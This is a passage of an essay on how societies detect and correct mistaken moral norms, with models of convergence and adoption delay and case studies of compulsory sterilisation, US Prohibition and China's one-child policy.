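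Permanent disagreement doesn't help either. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009), a group can keep several options under consideration by limiting information or by starting with extreme beliefs, but a group that does both never agrees. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many aids to group problem solving work by keeping solutions varied for a while before consensus. But a community can also be too slow to agree on a theory that works, as *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out. Intermittent contact is one compromise. *Collective cognition* reports that constant influence raises the average quality of solutions but lowers the quality of the best ones, because individuals explore less, while intermittent influence keeps the benefits.

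By this reasoning, the quarantine Burke wanted against revolutionary France would have preserved variety but made it harder for the English to learn from the result. Communities need to differ for long enough to produce evidence and then have enough contact to use it. *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, by Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, describes a further trade-off: a society that keeps enough variety to adapt when conditions change has to accept that some of its members live with worse solutions than the best available. When the solutions are moral norms, the people under the harsher marriage law suffer while everyone else learns from the comparison.

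### When groups converge on the average

Variety can also be worth keeping because different groups need different norms. Tomašev and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens when social influence overwhelms independent learning. They call the outcome normative mode collapse.

The model represents each person's values as a point in space, and some particular values would best suit the conditions that person lives in. Experience pulls people toward those values, and social influence pulls them toward their neighbours' values. A personal AI assistant pulls them toward its picture of the values they have held so far. If conditions stay the same, that picture eventually matches the person's current values and the assistant's pull disappears. Where people settle then depends on experience and social influence.

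The paper's example has two groups whose best values are +1 and −1. The simplest version treats each group as one person and joins them by a single link. Let *s* be the strength of social influence divided by the strength of independent learning. Where the forces balance, the first group's value *v* satisfies

(1 − v) − s(v − (−v)) = 0, so v = 1 / (1 + 2s)

and the second group settles at −*v*. The loss is the squared distance between a group's values and its best values.

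| Social influence relative to learning (*s*) | Where the groups settle | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 and −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | +0.33 and −0.33 | 0.44 |
| 10 | +0.05 and −0.05 | 0.91 |
| Without limit | both at 0 | 1 |

In the limit, everyone holds the average of all the groups' best values, and the average loss equals the variance of those best values. Here the best values are +1 and −1, so the average loss is ((+1)² + (−1)²) / 2 = 1. Both groups have moved the same distance to reach 0, but neither is content there.

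When two groups differ in size, members of the smaller one lose more. If 90% of people would do best at +1 and 10% at −1, everyone converges on 0.8. Each member of the majority then loses 0.04, and each member of the minority loses 3.24. The average loss is 0.36, which is again the variance, and the minority bears 90% of the total.

The loss in this model comes from people holding values that suit them badly, not from a failure to detect anything. Everyone still feels the pull of the values that would suit them best but gives it too little weight. If the same values suited everyone, the variance would be zero and convergence would cause no loss. The theorem therefore supports variety in norms about sharing water, which a desert and a rainy valley may need to handle differently, but not in norms about torture. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their model treats whatever suits current conditions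 as the right direction of change, although a society can adapt to harmful conditions. They add that real social networks keep much of their variety, which a model with unlimited social influence rules out.

Because the assistant's pull disappears, the theorem is about social influence in general. AI has a more direct effect in an extension of the model, where developers give every assistant a common set of values. These values pull everyone toward the same point even when social ties are weak. In practice, the strength of that pull depends on how similar chatbots' moral answers are and how much people heed them.

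### Hanson's cultural drift

Variety can shrink without AI. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* traces how players have begun games of Go, an ancient board game. After the Second World War, openings were most varied when players belonged to many small communities. Variety fell as players gathered into fewer, larger groups, a change that began with international play and continued with the internet and superhuman Go programs.

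Hanson thinks something similar has happened to norms. *Our Big Oops* compares cultural evolution to driving. A driver stays on the road only if the car's speed, the sharpness of the bends and the driver's reaction time are all within certain limits. Likewise, a culture stays adaptive, meaning able to sustain itself in its conditions, only if variety and selection are strong enough to keep up with changes in its surroundings and with its own drift.

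He argues that they were three centuries ago. The world then had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, which changed slowly. War, famine and disease struck often, and neighbours soon replaced a culture that went wrong. Since then, states have forced those cultures into a few hundred national ones, which have merged into a single worldwide elite culture. Cultures now hardly ever die, because of peace and wealth. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who push for large changes that have little to do with survival. The main selection pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

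Hanson worries about norms that are hard for one person to change alone because everyone else enforces them. Small trials of changes to such norms tend to fail, as the earlier example of duelling showed. He does not think that all innovation has suffered, since firms can still try new products and methods one at a time, and competition selects among them.

In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson argues that modern people prefer abstract values to specific rules, and that abstract values are harder to copy accurately. A child can copy a ban on working on Sundays exactly, but has to infer from many examples what it means to respect someone's autonomy. Errors in copying might cancel out if everyone learned from different examples, but Hanson thinks they often don't because so many people learn from the same films, songs and famous events. A widely used chatbot could become another shared source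 of examples, though it might also reduce copying errors if it explained values consistently.

Hanson's clearest evidence of drift is falling fertility, which is a poor test of morals. A commenter on the essay about abstraction notes that most people in 1500 would have been horrified to see women voting and owning land, or gay people living openly, and would have called these changes maladaptive too. Hanson's defence is that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants something to last needs a culture that can sustain itself. This is a fair reason to care about survival, but it doesn't show that a norm is good because it survives.

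*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose standpoint drift is a problem. If fast-growing groups such as the Amish replaced today's liberal cultures, as Hanson expects within a few centuries, selection would be working as it should. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that such a replacement would destroy. His alarm therefore depends on a judgment that those things are worth keeping, which birth rates cannot establish. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suspects that this reasoning is circular, because by Hanson's account the wish to protect cherished values from selection is also what is making the culture fail.

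Another objection is that people change their practices for reasons, without waiting for selection. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, who make this point about technology. Boyd thinks scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size than it was when villagers improved their tools by informal trial. Hanson answers that Boyd has overlooked the economic research on population and innovation. But the economist Charles Jones, who wrote one of the papers Hanson relies on, describes its results as "not a forecast".

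Moral reform has no equivalent of a laboratory, so the point about science only partly applies. Hanson could also reply that modern moral campaigns don't respond much to results. If so, better reasons would help, and those reasons would depend on evidence from places that do things differently.

Hanson's essay does not measure how much variety the world has lost, and the idea of a single elite culture is surely an exaggeration. If he is roughly right, though, each community that still lives differently is more useful as a comparison. The insular religious groups he expects to outlast everyone else would presumably also be among the last to take moral advice from a chatbot. But they differ from their neighbours in work, schooling, faith and technology, so it is hard to attribute the results to any one of their norms.

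## The delay between adopting a norm and seeing its harm

Comparing two communities with different norms is uninformative until those norms have had time to produce different results. The detection delay, the wait for usable evidence that a norm is harmful, can last from a few months to more than a lifetime, depending on the kind of harm.

### How long different harms take to show

Complaints are usually the first sign that a norm does harm. In early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, scientific journals proposed rules that ranged from banning AI-written text to requiring authors to disclose it. Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, objects that no journal makes authors disclose that a person corrected their English, so the new norm falls hardest on researchers who write in a second language. He submitted the paper in July 2023, so the delay was about half a year.

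Even when people notice a norm's harm early, they may be slow to reverse it. Baronchelli also describes Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour on country roads and 2 in cities, and required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of them. Any driver could notice the harm on the first day, but the act stayed in force for 31 years.

Effects on health often take years to show. In the middle of the twentieth century, doctors began to tell parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. *Gender-Affirming Treatment of Gender Dysphoria in Youth*, which retells the episode as a warning about medical advice based on weak evidence, says that the paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the position in his popular childcare book from 1956 until 1985. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) later pooled the old studies in *Infant sleeping position and the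 sudden infant death syndrome* and found that the evidence available by 1970 already put the odds of sudden infant death 2.93 times as high for front sleeping as for back sleeping. The estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval that started at 1.15, where 1 would mean no difference. The American Academy of Pediatrics did not publish its first guidelines recommending back sleeping until 1992, according to *Implementation of Safe Sleep Practice Recommendations for Infants in Inpatient Wards*, and deaths then fell significantly. Counting from Spock's 1956 edition, evidence of the harm took at most 14 years to appear in the research, and the Academy took another 22 to act on it.

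A norm's effects on children can take a generation to appear. On many kibbutzim, Israel's collective villages, people thought the community should raise children together, and the children slept in communal houses away from their parents. *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) reviewed 70 years of this practice and concluded that the collective sleeping was a problem, but that good group care did not necessarily do harm. Part of the evidence came from *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994), which compared 23 infants who slept communally with 25 who slept at home. The two groups were alike in temperament and quality of daytime care. According to *Attachment Goes to Court*, the study linked nights with unfamiliar watch-women to high rates of insecure attachment to mothers.

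The infants in that study were under two years old, so the harm developed within two years, not 70. Psychologists had no standard test of attachment until around 1970, and researchers could make this comparison only because some kibbutzim had already moved their children home. Finding out whether the effects last takes longer. Sidi (2020) reports that past findings on the emotional difficulties of kibbutz children were inconsistent, and that few researchers had studied these children as adults. Some effects of early care emerge late. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports this of people who spent their first years in Romanian orphanages, though they suffered far worse deprivation than kibbutz children did.

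Effects on population and institutions can take longer still. In 1974, as small families became normal in Japan, births fell below replacement level. The population kept growing until about 2008, because the large generations born earlier were still having children and had not yet reached old age. The full delay was longer than these 34 or so years, because the norm had begun to spread well before 1974. The effects on pension systems emerge over the decades after the population peaks. Whether a smaller population is a harm depends on the sense of moral error in use, but anyone who thinks it is would have waited more than a generation to see the population fall.

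### What lengthens the delay

The people a norm hurts may be unable to speak, or nobody may ask them. A baby cannot report that a sleeping position is dangerous. Children raised in a communal house can talk, but they have never lived any other way, and they are adults by the time they can compare their childhood with someone else's. PRI (2013) reported on *Children of the Sun*, an Israeli documentary that looked back at communal children's houses decades after their founding.

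People who could speak up may also hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran named this preference falsification in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. As quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he defines it as choosing a public preference that differs from one's private preference, the one a person would express without social pressure. Moral norms are especially prone to it because complaining about one can itself attract blame.

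Suppose that 60 of the 100 parents in a commune privately want their children home at night. Four will say so regardless, and the other 56 will speak only after at least ten people have. A visitor counts four dissenters and concludes that the norm suits nearly everyone, and this can go on for decades. If six more parents then find the courage to speak, the count reaches ten and the remaining 50 join in. Visible opposition rises from 4% to 60% in perhaps a few weeks, although nobody's private opinion has changed. A long silence is therefore weak evidence that a norm is harmless, and the harm may have begun long before a sudden outcry.

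It is hard to tell from a community's behaviour why it abandoned a norm. The Independent reports that Baram, the last kibbutz to give up its children's houses, had raised its children communally since 1949 and stopped after 50 years. A 67-year-old member insisted that the system had not failed and explained that "we changed because we were the last one left". If that was the real reason, Baram reversed its norm because other kibbutzim had, and its reversal adds no separate evidence of harm.

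People may also see the harm and blame something else, or find nothing to blame. *Awareness Regarding an Infant's Sleep Environment and Safe Sleep Practices* notes that researchers first described sudden infant death syndrome in 1969, and that by definition it remains unexplained after an autopsy and a review of the scene. It is also rare. *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland* gives a rate of 0.41 deaths per 1,000 live births between 1969 and 1980 in Finland, a low-risk country. At that rate, if a hospital delivered 1,000 babies a year, one of them would die about every two and a half years, too few for its doctors to notice that the babies who died had slept on their fronts. Doctors also recommended the position because they thought, plausibly, that it kept babies from choking on vomit.

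### Adoption against delay: an illustration

The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not describe any real norm. As in the earlier example, a norm starts with 1% of the population and spreads along a logistic curve. If it takes *T* years to reach 50%, and the first usable error signal arrives after *D* years, the share of people who hold the norm at that moment is

p = 1 / (1 + 99^(1 − D/T))

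| Years to reach 50% (*T*) | Years until the signal (*D*) | Share holding the norm when it arrives | Years lived under the norm by then, per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 24% | 115 |
| 2 | 15 | nearly 100% | 1,300 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 24% | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 9% | 4 |

The share of the population that a mistaken norm reaches before its harm is detected depends only on the adoption rate multiplied by the detection delay. If adoption becomes ten times faster and the delay stays at 15 years, a mistake that would have reached 24% of the population reaches everyone. If the delay also shrinks tenfold, the share returns to 24%, and people spend only a tenth as long under the norm. With a delay of one year, the mistake reaches fewer people than it did under slow adoption, and they live under it for less time. The delay may be harder to change than the adoption rate. AI tools that search complaints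 or health records might cut some delays from 15 years to one, but they cannot shorten the delay when a harm appears only after children grow up.

The curve treats the population as a single pool in which everyone eventually adopts the norm and nobody gives it up, but real norms often stall at the border of a group. It also stops at the signal, though people rarely act on a signal at once. In the slow case, the share rises from 24% to 29% during a year spent arguing about the evidence. In the fast case with a one-year delay, it rises from 9% to 50% during a year of argument, and to 91% after a second year. Quick detection therefore helps little unless people also respond quickly. Finally, the curve assumes that the delay is the same however many people have adopted the norm, but it often varies with that number.

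### Why late signals cause overshoot

Seeing a norm's harm late also makes it harder to correct the norm by the right amount, a problem well known to engineers who design automatic controls. For example, a person in a shower that responds slowly turns the tap toward hot, feels no change, turns it further and is scalded a few seconds later.

Suppose children do best with ten hours a week of unsupervised play, but a strict norm has long allowed them two. Each decade, people change the norm by half the gap they observe. If they can observe how today's children are doing, the hours rise from 2 to 6, then 8, then 9, and settle near ten. Now suppose the only evidence comes from young adults whose childhood was two decades ago. The hours still rise from 2 to 6 and then to 10, which is right. But the evidence at that point still comes from people who had two hours as children, so the norm rises to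 14, and later to 16. Evidence of neglect then comes in, and over the next fifty years the norm tightens until it allows only five and a half hours. The norm overshoots in both directions even though people respond sensibly to the evidence they have, because that evidence is out of date.

The simplest continuous version of the model supposes that people correct an error *x* in proportion to what it was *τ* years ago:

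dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

Here *k* is the strength of the correction. If *k* times *τ* is below about 0.37, the error shrinks smoothly. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, the norm swings past the right point, by less each time, and above 1.57 the swings grow. One remedy is gentler correction. If people in the example correct a quarter of the visible shortfall each decade, the hours peak at just over 11, but children have too little play for longer. The risk of overshooting is a better argument for Burke's caution than his reverence for old opinions, though it applies just as much to returning to an old norm as to adopting a new one.

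Societies can do better than this model if they know how old their evidence is. A government that has just relaxed a rule can wait to see how the first children raised under the new rule fare before relaxing it further. To do that, it must know roughly how long the harm would take to appear, and the front-sleeping case suggests that people often have no idea.

Corrections can also have late effects. The Finnish study found that diagnoses of flattened heads in infants rose as back sleeping spread. This doesn't justify returning to front sleeping, which was killing babies, but it gave parents and clinics a new problem to notice and fix.

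### Hard to foresee early, hard to undo late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that people cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument, which is about how to keep mistakes correctable. He favoured taking small steps, keeping fixed costs low and leaving several options open. He called a decision insensitive to error if people could find and fix a mistake quickly and lose little from it.

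Norms can become entrenched in much the same way as technologies. A kibbutz that moved its children home presumably had to find room for them in houses planned for couples, and new work for the people who had run the children's houses. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", in which planners who expect demand for electricity to grow build more power stations, consumers adjust to the extra supply, and the growth in demand seems to confirm the forecast. A norm can seem to be confirmed in the same way. Once every parent keeps children indoors, a child who plays outside has no other children or watchful neighbours around and really is less safe than before, which parents then see as evidence that the norm was right.

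Experts can also extend the delay. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the Kehoe problem, after the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure. When one person's judgment dominates a field, everyone who relies on it repeats that person's errors. A widely used chatbot could have a similar effect on moral questions.

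Some scholars doubt that Collingridge's dilemma is as hard to escape as it sounds. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions its assumptions about timing, knowledge and who holds power, and notes that Collingridge criticised it himself. He proposed dealing with ignorance by learning from similar past decisions. People could have done this with the kibbutz. By the 1950s, according to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, the psychologist William Goldfarb and colleagues had described children from institutions who could not form deep emotional ties with adoptive parents. The parallel was imperfect because kibbutz children saw their parents every day, but it was a reason to study early on how sleeping apart from their parents affected them.

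Baronchelli thinks AI makes the timing worse because it develops much faster than norms usually form. He is writing about the norms people need for using AI, such as whether a student may consult a chatbot, not the norms that chatbots might spread. His paper is an opinion piece and doesn't measure either speed. The mismatch he describes would make errors harder to correct. If a university adopts a rule for the chatbots of 2023 and learns by 2026 how it worked, its students are by then using quite different systems, so even an accurate finding no longer applies.

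Baronchelli's account of how norms spread without central direction is more directly relevant. Models, laboratory experiments and historical data suggest that several norms compete, possibly for a long time, before one wins very quickly. The winner need not be the best, since differences in quality have little effect unless they are very large. People can therefore compare norms while several still have followers, but they may get little warning before that period ends. Baronchelli gives universities as an example. Their different rules on AI could serve as a natural experiment, but they copy the first university to act or the most prestigious one, often before anyone has results.

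### When faster adoption brings evidence sooner

A rare harm is easier to find when more people adopt the norm that causes it. Suppose a norm seriously injures one adopter in 10,000 within its first year. A group of 1,000 adopters would have less than a 10% chance of seeing even one case in that year, while a million adopters would see about 100. In such a case, rapid adoption shortens the delay in detecting the harm.

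Gans (2024) models this idea in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. The model is about AI as a technology, but its logic also applies to norms. It has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance that anyone finds out by the second period equals the share of society that adopted it in the first.

Suppose that full adoption of a norm brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it does damage of 3 in each period if it is harmful, and that there is a 35% chance that it is. The expected gain in one period is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, so a society that could learn nothing would refuse. If people can drop the norm, however, full adoption tells them for certain whether it does harm, and they keep it only if it doesn't. Counting the second period at 90% of the first, the expected gain is

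−0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65 × 1 = 0.535

With the same norm and the same odds, the case for speed depends entirely on whether people can later drop the norm. If they can, they should all try it at once. If they cannot, trying it together has an expected value of −0.05 × 1.9 = −0.095. The best plan is then for about 46% of people to adopt the norm first and for the rest to follow only if no harm appears, which is worth about 0.09.

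Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion because they assume that learning about a technology takes time and does not depend on how many people have adopted it. Waiting then forgoes some benefits but does not slow learning. If some users may be unable to switch back, adoption should ideally start slowly and speed up only as time passes without a disaster and one comes to seem less likely. They make this assumption about learning mostly for simplicity, though they argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is in full use. Gans replies that laboratory tests may miss harms that arise only when many people change their behaviour in response to each other. Many moral norms cause harm in this way, as duelling did.

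For slow harms, Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is closer to the truth. If a million families adopt a new way of raising children this year, they will have to wait thirty years to learn how it affects thirty-year-olds, just as a thousand families would. The larger number only makes the answer more precise, and a thousand families may already be enough to detect a large effect. Gans's model avoids this problem because the signal, if it comes, always comes by the second period. The model also assumes that a signal of harm is unmistakable. With real norms, people usually have to compare adopters with non-adopters, and there are no non-adopters left once everyone has adopted the norm. People therefore learn best from rapid adoption when the harm shows within months, a substantial group has held back, and adopters can easily abandon the norm. Gans's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends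 small-scale experiments that reveal harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

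## Three rapid moral consensuses and what their reversal took

Some mistaken norms are much harder to drop than others, as three twentieth-century policies show. Indiana began compulsory sterilisation in 1907 and repealed the last of its sterilisation laws 67 years later. China limited most couples to one child for about 35 years. The United States repealed its nationwide ban on alcohol after less than 14 years.

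In each case a law enforced a moral judgment, and sometimes people abandoned one long before the other.

### Compulsory sterilisation

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* (2015) traces it to English intellectuals of the late nineteenth century, especially Francis Galton, and describes how American Progressives took it up. Indiana's 1907 law, the first to require sterilisation, covered certain people in state custody. The law, reprinted in Macmillan's *Indiana Sterilization Law (1907)*, starts from the claim that "heredity plays a most important part in the transmission of crime, idiocy, and imbecility".

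Eleven more states passed sterilisation laws by 1913. The US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). According to The Conversation's *Forced sterilization policies in the US targeted minorities and those with disabilities*, 31 states eventually followed Indiana, and Nazi Germany modelled its 1933 law on Indiana's and California's. German courts approved at least 400,000 sterilisations.

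Agreement was even broader in Sweden. Its sterilisation laws of 1934 and 1941 passed with hardly any disagreement between the parties, according to *Redogörelse för steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige åren 1935–1975 och regeringens åtgärder* (2001), the Swedish government's report to parliament on the findings of an official inquiry. Few doctors or officials objected in principle, although some asylum doctors routinely applied to have patients sterilised and others hardly ever did.

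Opposition was stronger elsewhere. The Indiana Historical Bureau records that Governor Thomas Marshall halted sterilisations in 1909 and that the state's supreme court struck down the law in 1921 for denying people due process. Indiana brought sterilisation back in 1927 with a right of appeal. Pierce Butler, the US Supreme Court's only Catholic, was the sole dissenter in *Buck v. Bell* and gave no reasons. Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation in the encyclical *Casti Connubii* at the end of 1930. In Britain, Galton's country, the House of Commons voted 167 to 89 in July 1931 against letting a member introduce a bill for voluntary sterilisation.

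Britain had no such law and Indiana suspended its programme for years, so people could compare outcomes with and without one. The comparison could settle little at the time, because eugenicists promised a healthier population some generations later, and a supporter could always answer that it was too early to tell.

The harm appeared at once. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, an Indiana prisoner named Millard refused sterilisation in 1907 and fought the doctor, who operated anyway. If testimony counts as an error signal, the detection delay was a few months at most. The signal had no effect because officials had already decided to discount the word of the people the law applied to. The Swedish inquiry likewise found that people the authorities had coerced had very little chance of making themselves heard.

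Swedish doctors reported nearly 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975, 93% of them on women. From a sample of the case files, the inquiry judged that about half of the patients had sought the operation freely and about 9% had not consented. Another 24% had agreed in circumstances close to coercion, for example because an institution would not otherwise release them or because they needed permission for an abortion. A further 10% of the files showed signs of persuasion or pressure. When the story became a scandal in 1997, the Los Angeles Times' *Sterilization Effort in Sweden for Racial Purposes Is Revealed* reported that governments had sterilised 60,000 women to rid society of "inferior" racial types. The inquiry's findings were more mixed, but they still imply that roughly 27,000 people did not choose freely.

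In 1947 Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the state, warned parliament that institutions were making sterilisation a condition of release, although the law required consent. Neither parliament nor the government visibly responded. Members of parliament criticised the law's coercive provisions in motions in 1955 and 1960, and the government appointed an inquiry in 1972. Practice changed well before the law did. Sterilisations in institutions fell sharply in the early 1950s, possibly because of the ombudsman's criticism and a press scandal in 1950, and by the time the law was replaced the great majority of patients were volunteers. But until then doctors could still sterilise people against their will, and in a small number of cases they did so into the 1970s.

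The exposure of Nazi eugenics did not immediately end the American sterilisation programmes. University of Vermont figures show 603 sterilisations in Indiana between 1944 and 1950, a slightly higher yearly rate than in the mid-1930s, and in some other states the numbers rose during the 1950s and 1960s. *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* puts the American total at about 60,000 by the Second World War, but the Center for Genetics and Society gives about 64,000 for the whole period from 1907 to 1974. That would leave only about 4,000 for the post-war decades, which seems too few given the state figures, so 60,000 is probably closer to a total for the whole period than to a wartime count.

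Involuntary sterilisation lasted partly because its supporters found a new argument for it. From the late 1930s, American advocates defended it as a way to protect vulnerable women from unwanted pregnancy. Swedish officials also shifted their justification from heredity toward family planning and the health of exhausted mothers. Refuting the claim about heredity was then no longer enough to end the practice.

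Indiana repealed its sterilisation laws in 1974. In 1975 Sweden's parliament replaced its law with one that allows sterilisation only at a person's own request, but it hardly discussed whether the state had wronged anyone. That discussion came after the newspaper articles of 1997. From 1999 Sweden paid 175,000 kronor to each person who qualified, and almost 1,600 people had received the money by 2002, according to Eugenics Archive. Only the living could receive it, and the board rejected about 50 early applications because the applicant had died while waiting.

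No payment could give these people children. The legal reversal was also incomplete. The Greenfield Reporter points out that *Buck v. Bell* still stands, and ILGA-Europe's *Swedish Parliament to pay compensation for forced sterilisation of trans people* reports that, until 2013, Sweden required sterilisation of anyone who wanted legal recognition of a change of gender. Sweden's parliament had rejected compulsory sterilisation in another law nearly four decades earlier.

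### Prohibition in the United States

Prohibition spread county by county before it became national law. García-Jimeno (2011), in an early version of *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, dates the movement to a campaign by Ohio women in the 1870s. In 1900 no more than 15% of American counties had some form of prohibition, and just before the Eighteenth Amendment almost 80% did. The states ratified the amendment in January 1919, and it took effect a year later.

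Baptists, Methodists and evangelicals led the campaign. They were a minority at first, but the two main parties were so evenly matched in many places that a bloc of temperance voters could decide an election. By the time the House of Representatives voted on the amendment, both parties backed it by about two to one.

Prohibition is an awkward case for the view that gradual, scattered trials catch mistakes, because Americans had tried it locally for decades and still misjudged it. The local trials were poor tests because dry communities barely needed the law, wet ones ignored it, and drinkers could have alcohol shipped in from another state. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills, 2004) finds that state prohibitions had little effect on deaths from the liver disease that heavy drinking causes. Small bans with open borders could not show what would happen when a national ban drove the trade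 underground.

South Carolina also restricted liquor sales in the 1890s. *Blind Tigers and Redtape Cocktails* estimates that homicide rose by 30 to 60% in the counties that enforced the law more vigorously, but voters in 1919 did not have this modern statistical estimate.

Prohibition always had vocal opponents. Brewers fought the dry laws in court, and President Wilson vetoed the Volstead Act, the law that enforced the Prohibition amendment, but Congress overrode him. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. García-Jimeno attributes the repeal mainly to the moral views of the state's large urban population, since crime had not yet peaked.

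The evidence on drinking is indirect, because nobody recorded illegal sales. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel use deaths, mental health statistics and crime to estimate that consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to between 60 and 70% within several years. García-Jimeno (2016), in the published version of *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, similarly puts the market at 60% after its rebound. Dills credits the national ban with a fall of about 10 to 20% in cirrhosis deaths. But Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concludes that the ban had a modest effect and may even have increased drinking. Such disagreement is possible because cirrhosis takes years to develop and other influences on it changed in the same period. Most of these estimates fit a sharp early fall followed by a partial recovery,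 so the ban probably did some of what its supporters wanted.

Prohibition also did unexpected harm. García-Jimeno attributes a 15% increase in the homicide rate to its enforcement. Federal prosecutions under the ban rose from just over 100 per million inhabitants in 1920 to almost 500 in 1925, when they made up 80% of all federal criminal prosecutions.

The effects of Prohibition varied widely because local police, judges and juries decided how seriously to take the law. Idaho, Oregon and Washington largely accepted it. Detroit, Boston and New York barely enforced it, particularly in the later 1920s, and Southern authorities enforced it mainly against Black people. Arrests for drunkenness in Western cities fell from 22.5 per 1,000 people in the 1910s to 13.9 in the 1920s, while in Southern cities they hardly changed.

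García-Jimeno uses these differences to explain how opinion turned. In his model, each person has a fixed moral view of drinking and a changing belief about whether a ban will increase crime. Voters choose how strictly their city enforces the ban, and enforcement affects the murder rate. People revise their beliefs when they see the murder rate, and the city adjusts enforcement in response. He estimates that in 1919 Americans disagreed sharply about the morality of drinking but were almost uniformly optimistic about the effects of banning it.

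A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how such learning works. A voter starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the ban breeds murder, which is odds of 1 to 9. In a city with strict enforcement, a year with many murders is twice as likely if the ban breeds murder as if it does not. After *n* such years the odds are

(1/9) × 2^n

After four years the odds reach 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. In a city that hardly enforces the ban, the same kind of year might be only 1.2 times as likely, and four of them would raise the probability to just 19%. People therefore learn soonest that a law is bad where it is enforced most strictly.

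García-Jimeno's simulations also imply that quiet non-compliance protects people from a mistaken norm but hides the evidence against it. If Americans had been less optimistic about Prohibition at the start, their cities would have enforced it less and fewer people would have died, but public opinion would have changed more slowly. A more polarised country would have learned faster but suffered more crime.

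By the late 1920s the opposition was well organised. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment began advertising the ban's ill effects in 1928, and a national women's organisation for repeal followed in 1929. Support for legal alcohol in referendums rose by about 30 percentage points in the Northeast, 20 in the Midwest and West, and 10 in the South. The Twenty-First Amendment ended the national ban in December 1933. In García-Jimeno's model, support rose because of what people learned about crime. But the Depression had also made the jobs and taxes from a legal liquor trade more attractive, which probably hastened repeal.

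Prohibition was reversed relatively quickly, partly because its supporters could turn against it without renouncing their moral views. The philanthropist John D. Rockefeller Jr., a committed prohibitionist, came "slowly and reluctantly" to believe that the ban had increased drinking and lawbreaking. He could oppose the ban and still think alcohol was an evil. The ban also harmed voters themselves, and newspapers were reporting the harm within a few years. Most adults remembered life before the ban, so legal drinking was familiar to them.

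Repeal could not bring back the people killed in the meantime. It also let states keep bans of their own. Six stayed dry after 1933, although four of them allowed beer, and several others sold liquor through state-run outlets. Americans had given up a uniform national rule without having to agree on a new one.

### China's one-child policy

China's leaders adopted the one-child policy in 1980, and the consensus behind it was mostly their own. Liang Zhongtang, a demographer who taught at a Communist Party school, told The Christian Science Monitor that ordinary people had strongly opposed the policy from the start (*Chinese county reins in birth-rate*). In a 2010 interview with Marketplace, he recalled seeing a woman whom officials had forced onto the abortion table, her eyes "full of fear, doubt, blame and hate". As with sterilisation, testimony about the harm was available almost immediately.

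Farming families needed labour and often wanted a son, so from the mid-1980s the government gradually let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. In 1984 Liang proposed letting couples have two children if they married late and waited between births, and the next year Shanxi province let him try this in Yicheng, a mostly rural county. The experiment eased state control of births without ending it. Couples had to marry three years later than the legal minimum, the mother had to be 24 at the first birth and 30 at the second, and one parent then had to accept sterilisation (Qin and Wang 2017, *Too early or too late*).

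China Daily (2013) reports that Yicheng's population grew by 22.8% between 1982 and 2010, compared with 29.8% for China and 41.2% for Shanxi. These figures seem to support Liang, but the slower growth may only reflect Yicheng's birth rate, which was already unusually low before the experiment began. In 1984 the county had 11 births per 1,000 people, while the average for other counties in the province was over 14.

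Qin and Wang deal with this problem by estimating what Yicheng's birth rate would have been under the one-child limit. Their estimate is a weighted average of the birth rates in five other Shanxi counties, with weights chosen to match Yicheng's rate as closely as possible in every year from 1972 to 1984. If Yicheng's actual rate then diverges from the estimate, the exemption is the likely reason. The two did not diverge significantly from 1985 to 1990, perhaps because officials enforced both policies loosely. Yicheng had 2.35 more births per 1,000 people than estimated in 2000, and 1.97 more in 2010.

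To see whether chance could explain the gap, Qin and Wang repeat the procedure for all the other counties, as if each had received the exemption. Yicheng's gap was larger than those of 96.5% of counties in 2000 and 92.2% in 2010. The match is imperfect, since 93% of Yicheng's people were classed as agricultural, compared with 56% of the substitute's. Urban people tend to have fewer children, so the true effect may be smaller.

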